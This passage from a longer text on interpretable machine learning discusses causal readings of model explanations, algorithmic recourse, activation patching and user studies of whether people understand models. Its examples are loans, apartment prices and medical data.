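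The data alone also do not show which variable causes the other. In Zhao and Hastie's example, an extra hour of study raises a student's grade. A teacher can use the grades to estimate, perhaps accurately, how long each student studied, but giving a student extra points will not change how long she studied.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, with air pollution as the feature of interest. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features block every back-door path. Under these assumptions, the curves from three black boxes suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until it passes a certain level, where they drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder missing from the data. They recommend using such plots to suggest causal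 hypotheses, then testing them with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Effects that pass through other features

The condition that no other feature may be an effect of X is easy to break. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulated parental income P, school funding F and graduates' salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

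If P rises from 1 to 1.5, funding rises from 2 to 6.75 on average and salaries rise from 1 to 4.5. With funding held fixed, the same rise in P lowers salaries by 1.25. Partial dependence holds funding fixed, so even for a perfect model it would show the fall of 1.25 rather than the total gain of 3.5.

The fitted model may not recover the true relationship. When Loftus and colleagues fitted a random forest to these data, its partial dependence curve rose with parental income, although the true direct effect of income is negative. Income and funding rise together in the data, so the forest probably had too few cases of rich parents and poorly funded schools to separate their effects. As an alternative to partial dependence, they pair the predictive model with a causal model of its features. When the analyst raises income, the causal model raises funding accordingly, and both new values go into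 the forest. The resulting curve shows how the forest's output responds to a realistic change, but the analyst has to supply or estimate the causal model.

Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in the Boston data. Houses far from the city's employment centres cost more, but the ICE curves fall with distance, at least close to the centres. Buyers seem to pay more for the nearer of two districts with the same crime rate, schools and so on.

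The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data may also have been a causal effect that passed through intensive care. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know what effect asthma would have if patients were treated at home. Statisticians call this a *controlled direct effect*, and the records held few patients who could be used to estimate it.

Another approach is to give the model only features that are known causes. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), an ordinary model relied substantially on a personnel variable that had no causal link to the outcome, while boosted trees trained in line with the causal graph relied on the two true causes. Restricting features this way can reduce accuracy. If the bank with the phone contracts dropped its proxy and had nothing to replace it, the AUC would fall from 0.62 to 0.5, even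 though the model with the proxy was fully readable. Requiring causal features is therefore separate from requiring interpretability, and may reduce accuracy more.

### What a refused applicant should change

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a person how her features would have had to differ to change the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They define such an explanation as keeping all the other features the same, and the ideal one changes as little as possible. Producing one requires no knowledge of causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

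The last of these uses does require causal knowledge. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose a model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of any raise, a salary of $85,000 would also bring her savings to $28,000, which is enough for approval. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as she needs. A counterfactual can also recommend too small a change if that change worsens another feature.

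Even advice that gets a borrower approved may not lower her risk of default. Suppose the bank in the phone contract example approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 10%. It can truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had a contract. If she signs one, her predicted risk falls from 21% to 9%, but her actual risk stays the same. If all 500 borrowers without a contract sign one, everyone has one and 15% default. After the bank retrains its model, the model predicts a 15% risk for everyone, so the bank refuses them all, including the people who had contracts from the start.

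*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) separates *acceptance*, a change in the decision, from *improvement*, a change in what the model is trying to predict. A hospital visitor who takes cough drops may pass a Covid screening model while remaining just as infectious. In simulations where such gaming was possible and took little effort, standard counterfactual advice led to almost no improvement. When a model judged job applicants to be poor programmers, the standard advice was only ever to polish their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When the advice had to improve their actual programming ability, it was to get a degree or experience. This took more effort but worked far better with other, equally accurate models.

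The difference is larger after retraining. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated people who followed the advice and then applied again to an updated model. With data on college grades, acceptances fell by nearly 80% after the update among people who followed standard advice, but did not fall among those advised to change causes. The researchers deliberately made gaming the model easier than changing causes, so the size of the drop depends on that choice.

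They also prove that advice to change a real cause can fail. In their example, half of the applicants have a degree, 55% of those are qualified, and the company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor activity on GitHub, and these people tend to lack an unrecorded trait, autonomy. If they all earn degrees, about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of all degree holders are qualified, so the updated model rejects all degree holders. The degree did help some people, but those who took the advice still tended to lack autonomy, and their new applications no longer showed this.

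In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose that lenders design the model and the advice together. The lender predicts how borrowers will respond to the advice, trains the model on the predicted responses and repeats this until the model stops changing. They prove that this process converges if the responses are not too strong. On credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. However, the lender must know how the features affect one another. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true causal equations, nobody can guarantee that advice will work. They instead look for actions that succeed with high probability.

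Counterfactual explanations can still help people contest a decision. "You would have been approved with a phone contract" is poor advice, but it gives the applicant strong grounds for a complaint because it accurately describes what the model responds to.

### Importance across many good models

The answer can also depend on which accurate model the analyst fit. Rudin and colleagues scrambled features in several models of the FICO credit data and measured how much each model's loss rose.

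| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models' accuracies differ by less than their margins of error, yet the share of the credit limit in use is the most important of the three features in the logistic regression and irrelevant in the additive model. Each importance figure correctly describes its own model. The features carry overlapping information, so one model can get from the outside risk estimate what another gets from the share of the credit limit in use.

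The proposed remedy is to measure importance across the whole Rashomon set. An analyst can report a feature's lowest and highest importance among the good models. Rudin told Scallan that this sorts features into those that are always important, never important, and important only in some good models. A more elaborate version, the *Rashomon Importance Distribution*, also guards against quirks of the sample by resampling the data many times, finding the good models for each sample, and reporting how a feature's importance is distributed over all of them. Rudin and colleagues say that this identifies the features behind complex data more accurately than other approaches.

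A range of this kind protects the analyst from an arbitrary choice of model, but not from a confounder. Every good model of the bank's original records relies on the phone contract, so the contract would count as "always important" even though it doesn't affect anyone's repayment. A real cause can also count as "never important". If parental income affected salaries only through school funding, an accurate model that included funding would not need income, even though raising parental income would raise salaries. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for these measures, warns that importance does not imply a causal effect.

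### Causes without a single model

Breiman wrote that statisticians use data both to predict and "to get information about the underlying data mechanism". As Rudin reads him, he valued simple models partly because they could help reveal which variables cause the outcome. Rudin thinks predicting an outcome and finding its causes are separate jobs. A model that predicts reoffending from past crimes can be readable and useful even though, in her view, the past crimes don't cause the later ones. A geneticist who wants to know which gene causes a trait may not care about prediction.

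For causal questions, Rudin prefers methods that do not depend on any one model. One is the Rashomon Importance Distribution. Another, *almost matching exactly*, estimates how a feature affects a particular person by comparing people who are nearly identical to them except for that feature. To learn whether a phone contract makes a 40-year-old with modest debts less likely to default, the analyst compares the default rates of similar people with and without contracts. Anyone can inspect the matched group and object that two people in it are not similar enough to compare.

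Rudin is right that this does not require a readable model, and the FICO table shows the risk of drawing causal conclusions from a single readable model. But matching relies on the same assumption as the back-door formula. The bank cannot match borrowers on job security if it never recorded that, so even among matched borrowers, those with contracts would default less often. Rudin's claim that such methods work "fairly reliably" therefore depends on how complete the records are, whether or not the methods use a model.

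### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Nobody can check directly for a confounder that is missing from the data, but an analyst can calculate how strong it would have to be. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed the *E-value* for this in 2017. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, with RR above 1, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Borrowers without a phone contract default 21/9 ≈ 2.33 times as often as those with one, which gives an E-value of about 4.1. To explain away the whole difference, a hidden confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 4.1 with both the missing contract and default, or a weaker link to one and a stronger link to the other.

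Job insecurity is strong enough to explain the apparent risk ratio of 2.33. It is 4 times as common among borrowers without a contract (80% compared with 20%) and makes default 5 times as likely. A confounder that is a times as common in one group and makes the outcome b times as likely can produce an apparent risk ratio of up to ab/(a + b − 1). Here that limit is 20/8 = 2.5. A bank that had never recorded job security could still have asked its loan officers whether its files were missing any factor that strong.

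With a risk ratio of only 1.2, the E-value is about 1.7, a strength of confounding that many unrecorded traits could reach. The E-value is only an aid to judgement because, whether high or low, it doesn't show whether a confounder that strong exists. It also doesn't account for colliders or badly measured features.

A useful second check is a *negative control*, in which the analyst looks for an association that the supposed cause could not have produced. If people who signed phone contracts last year were already defaulting less often before they signed, the contracts cannot explain that difference.

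### Experiments inside a network

Researchers can find out which internal parts of a network produce an output by running experiments that nobody could run on borrowers. They can set any activation to any value and recompute everything that follows, so no hidden common cause can interfere. They lose this advantage if they only compare outputs across inputs. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that confounding returns when an explanation uses broad features of an image instead of pixels. If most red-headed birds in a collection of images sit in front of leaves, a model may score red-headed birds higher because of the leaves.

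*Activation patching* copies part of the network's internal state from one run to another. The quotation-mark task from OpenAI's sparse transformers is a convenient example:

1. Run the model on code in which a double quotation mark opens the text, and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the same code with a single mark, but replace one neuron's activation with the stored value.
3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and see how far the output moves towards a double mark.

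Analysts often report the share of the difference that the patch restores:

(patched output − single-mark output) / (double-mark output − single-mark output)

If the log-odds of closing with a double mark are +4 in the first run, −4 in an unpatched run with the single mark, and +2 with the patch, the patch produces 6/8, or 75%, of the difference between the unpatched runs. This shows that the neuron's value is a cause of the output for these two inputs, which a written description of when the neuron is active could not show.

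A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, replacing one of them has no effect, although both take part. Interactions can also hide an effect, as they can in partial dependence. In a network that refuses applicants whose income and loan are in different currencies, patching the neuron for the income's currency turns some refusals into approvals and some approvals into refusals, so its average effect can be zero. Patching may also create combinations of activations that no real input produces, just as changing one field in a hospital's records can create a pregnant man.

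*Causal abstraction* tests an account of the whole computation. The analyst writes a small causal model, for example "check whether the currencies match, then approve if they do", and names the part of the network that is supposed to hold the result of the check. The analyst then runs the network on an applicant with matching currencies, but replaces that part's activation with the one from an applicant whose currencies differ. The small model predicts a refusal. The analyst repeats this for many pairs of applicants and counts how often the network's output matches the small model's prediction.

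Causal abstraction is a stricter test than fidelity, which compares only final outputs. A surrogate that used the applicant's postcode to reach the same decisions as the network could have perfect fidelity, but it would fail this test unless some part of the network played the causal role that the surrogate assigned to the postcode. Causal abstraction therefore partly answers Rudin's objection to surrogates.

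The result holds only for the kinds of input that the analyst tried, and more than one small model may pass the test. The test is harder to pass if a "part" must be a single neuron or a simple direction in the activations. If a part can be any function of thousands of activations, however complicated, that function may itself do the computing that the analyst attributes to the network.

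## Experiments on whether people understand models

In the benchmarks and case studies, researchers classed trees, scorecards and additive models as interpretable, and forests and networks as black boxes, without checking what people could do with them. To test this, experimenters show people a model, or an explanation of one, and give them a task. The most common task is *forward simulation*, in which a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output. It is a practical test of what Lipton called simulatability.

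### School staff and property workers

Bell and colleagues chose two tasks that a public body might give to a model. The first was to identify Portuguese students likely to fail their final year, so that a school could tutor a quarter of its students. The second was to identify houses in King County, Washington, that would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect a quarter of all houses. For the first task they recruited 168 people who worked in schools, and for the second they recruited 168 who worked in property.

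The experiment compared four systems: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear regression with its formula, a random forest with SHAP values for the individual case, and the same forest without them. Each participant saw one interpretable system and one black box, in random order. For each system, they predicted the output for one student or house, named the feature that mattered most to the system overall, and rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

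Neither task showed a significant difference between the interpretable systems and the black boxes. Both groups of workers rated the interpretable systems more confusing, and the property workers also felt they understood them less well.

The tree diagram misled many of the property workers. Of the 76 who saw it, 30 said living area was the most important feature and 24 said the size above ground. Only 20 chose the house's grade, the answer given by 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear model. Bell and colleagues found that people tended to pick the feature at the root of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions told them how important each feature was. The mistake is understandable because every case passes through the root, but analysts usually measure a feature's importance in a tree by adding up the improvement from every split that uses it, so a feature with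 several later splits can overtake the one at the root. School staff had less trouble with their tree. Of the 83 who saw it, 65 chose first-year grades, compared with 92% of those who saw the other systems.

These results are weak evidence that people understand random forests. Everyone received a list of each feature's importance to the system, so even the forest without SHAP came with a post-hoc explanation. The list also contained the answer to the second task. Each person made only one prediction per system. With 160 answers for each kind of system, the share of correct answers has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points, so the study could have missed a real difference of several points.

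Overall accuracy was close too, with only one percentage point between the best black box and the best interpretable model in both tasks. Bell and colleagues also measured precision among the top 25%, the share of correct cases in the quarter that the model ranks highest. For houses, XGBoost reached 85% and the best interpretable model, a decision tree, 78%. With XGBoost, seven more of every 100 inspections would have gone to houses above the threshold. For students, XGBoost and logistic regression tied at 77%. However, participants saw a random forest instead of XGBoost. Its precision on houses was 78%, the same as the tree's, so the experiment did not test how well people understood the more precise black box.

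### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

In that study, the systems differed both in what people saw and in what the models predicted. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied only what people saw. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price.

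People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, so they could calculate the output themselves. People who saw the eight-feature model's weights were the worst, below those who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model departed from the model's predictions about as much as people with the eight-feature black box. People with any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but on average they did worse than the model alone.

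The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to it. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, participants again saw the model first, and the harm from seeing the weights returned, except among those who also got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

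A bank can therefore avoid much of the harm without permanently hiding its model. It could ask loan officers for their own judgement first, flag unusual applications, and show the weights only on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest all three.

Other researchers have also found that too much information hinders people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants, where Narayanan and colleagues found that longer explanations with more concepts to keep in mind made people slower and less satisfied. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people drew correct conclusions more often from feature importance or a plot of the model's decisions than from the model's own structure, although only the structure contained complete information. Automated tests of fidelity cannot detect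 this problem. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features could score well on their tests and still be useless to a practitioner.

### Ratings from medical students

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, measured both accuracy and explainability, the two axes of the kind of chart that DARPA had made popular. They trained five types of model to detect heart disease from the records of 303 patients and brain tumours from 3,762 scans. They then showed 201 medical students how each model presented its predictions, without revealing its accuracy, and asked them to rate the explanation from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

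| Model | Accuracy, heart records | Rating, heart records | Accuracy, brain scans | Rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The students' ratings of explainability formed three groups, with the tree and the forest at the top, linear regression and the support vector machine in the middle, and the network at the bottom. The usual chart would put linear regression at the most explainable end and show explainability falling steadily as accuracy rises. In an earlier study with four data sets, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) also found that users see a less gradual trade-off than the chart implies, and that the trade-off varies with the situation.

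Some of these results reflect the set-up more than the models. The students rated the forest almost as highly as a single tree, probably because they did not see all of its 100 trees. The linear regression classified 44% of the scans correctly, but answering "no tumour" every time would have been correct for 55%, so this regression is a poor representative of linear models.

The ratings also measure only what students thought of an explanation. In a second survey, 98 people rated explanations of the neural network's decisions on brain scans. The median rating was 2 for the network alone and 6 when the researchers highlighted the relevant area or showed similar scans, compared with 4 for the tree on the same kind of scan. A highlighted tumour looks convincing whether or not the network used it, and research on saliency maps had already shown that such impressions prove little. Herm and colleagues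 say that they measured perception, not understanding or performance.

### Rules against weights

Trees and linear models both count as interpretable, but earlier experiments gave conflicting results on which are easier for people to use. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared them in an experiment with 340 participants. A neural network used six features to classify either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Participants got a surrogate of the network, which was a small tree, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the surrogate on screen and sometimes from memory. For another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the network's decision by changing one feature.

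Neither the tree nor the weights led to better predictions in every test. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 79% of the outputs correctly, against 66% for people who could see the weights. On wine, people working from memory got 72% right if they had learned the weights and 64% if they had learned the tree. The researchers attribute this partly to the data, since the features of mushrooms relate less linearly to the outcome. The surrogates matched the network in 90% of cases, so someone who applied one perfectly would have scored 90%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

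Working out which change would reverse a decision was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with a tree. A refused loan applicant faces the same task, and the low scores suggest that giving her a readable model may help her less than telling her which change would work.

People also disagree about what makes an explanation clear. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 others found them hard to understand and complained that the rules came without reasoning. For example, a three-rule list shows an applicant which rule led the bank to refuse her loan but doesn't explain why the bank has that rule.

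### Explanations of black boxes in 2026

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested explanations on 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. One group got no explanation and another got importance scores. A third group saw one altered version of the house that would have changed the prediction, and a fourth saw a range of such changes. When they could see the prediction and explanation, people who were shown ranges estimated the true price better than people given no explanation. They also chose more often to let the model decide, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

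The paper presents this as evidence that ranges are clearly superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. When participants later had to predict the model's output for new houses, none of the explanations helped. The ranges apparently helped people judge the predictions they were shown without teaching them how the model worked.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked how accurate an explanation has to be before people can learn from it. They drew wavy lines and hid either a peak or a valley in each. A simulated AI labelled the line "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley, and a coloured band was meant to show the part of the line that had decided the label. The band was in exactly the right place for some of the 200 participants and partly off target for others. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone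 predicted 20 labels without feedback.

| Overlap between the band and the true location | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52% |

Guessing gives 50%, so people learned almost nothing from an explanation that was 70% correct. This supports Rudin's concern about explanations that are only partly faithful, although a 70% overlap differs from a surrogate that agrees with its network 70% of the time. Even a perfect explanation often failed. In the group with correct bands, some people did very well but others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could say that the AI was detecting peaks and valleys.

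Some participants predicted the labels well but described the wrong pattern. People can therefore pass a forward simulation test with a false idea of the model, much as a surrogate can match a network's decisions by using an applicant's postcode. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their scores only when the explanations were fully correct, which is another reason not to treat ratings like the medical students' as a measure of understanding.

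### Who took part, and for how long

Most participants were lay people who were new to the model and used it for less than an hour. Those in Baer and colleagues' experiment took about 12 minutes. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day for a year would probably learn to predict its scores far better, but might also learn to stop looking at the scorecard. Experiments this short cannot detect either change.

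The results may also overstate how well people understand the explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave participants what they describe as a straightforward check on whether they had understood the display, and excluded the roughly 300 people who failed, nearly half of those who took it. The scores of 79% and 66% therefore come from people who had already shown they could read a small tree or a list of weights, and the general public would presumably do worse.

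There is little evidence from experts. Bell and colleagues recruited people from the right professions, but they judged strangers' records with nothing at stake. The medical students only imagined that they were physicians. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Nalepa, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people whose knowledge of data science, charts and the mushrooms in the data varied. The interviews revealed limitations in common explanation methods and a need to design for each group separately. None of these studies observed practising doctors or loan officers making real decisions. Knowledge of the subject could matter a great deal, as it did when doctors saw the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

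### Predicting an output and finding a fault

Someone who can predict every output of a model can catch its errors only if they also know something that isn't built into it. In the apartment experiments, participants needed to know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms. Seeing the model's weights did not help them notice this mismatch and drew their attention elsewhere.

But people can also find a fault by studying the model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they designed the three-bathroom apartment. They note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. In the pneumonia project, people also found the fault by studying readable rules, not while deciding about a patient.

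The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that showing busy decision-makers a clear model will make them catch its mistakes, but not against giving the model to auditors who have time to read it. Researchers could test its use in auditing by planting faults in a readable model and in an explained black box, then counting the faults that auditors find in each.

### The trade-off when people are the measure

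If interpretability means what people can do with a model, a bank cannot read it off the model's type. It has to choose a task and a minimum score, and the accuracy it gives up depends on both. Take the earlier example of a small tree, a larger tree and the best model of any kind, here a network. Suppose the bank tests its loan officers and gets these results:

| Model | Error | Outputs that officers predict correctly |
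|---|---|---|
| 4-leaf tree | 26% | 90% |
| 16-leaf tree | 23.5% | 78% |
| Network with an explanation | 23% | 70% |

The bank gives up three percentage points of accuracy if it requires a score of 85%, half a point at 75%, and nothing at 65%. The models might rank differently if the bank tests whether officers can tell applicants what to change. A bank that tests only prediction might also accept a network whose explanation is false, since people can predict outputs for the wrong reasons.

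The bank could also measure the accuracy of the final decisions its officers make after seeing the model's advice. A model with an error of 23% is no improvement over one with 23.5% if officers overrule it more often when it is right. In the apartment experiments, the people who saw all eight weights made the worst estimates of any group with a model, although the model gave everyone the same advice on ordinary apartments.

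Some researchers want to use people's judgements while building the model. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had people rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one on customers who leave a phone company and one on the physical signs of smoking. They selected the ten most useful features in each and kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether users understand the resulting explanations better.

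The readable models that come close to boosted trees in accuracy are often much bigger than those used in the experiments on understanding. The largest model in the apartment experiments had eight weights, and the largest tree in the wine and mushroom experiment had three levels. In Kentucky, the EBM came close to XGBoost in accuracy, but the three-row scorecard did not. An EBM with dozens of curves and pairwise maps may be closer to the eight-weight model that confused people than to the two-weight model they could predict. The small study of bike-rental plots is a start on testing models of that kind.
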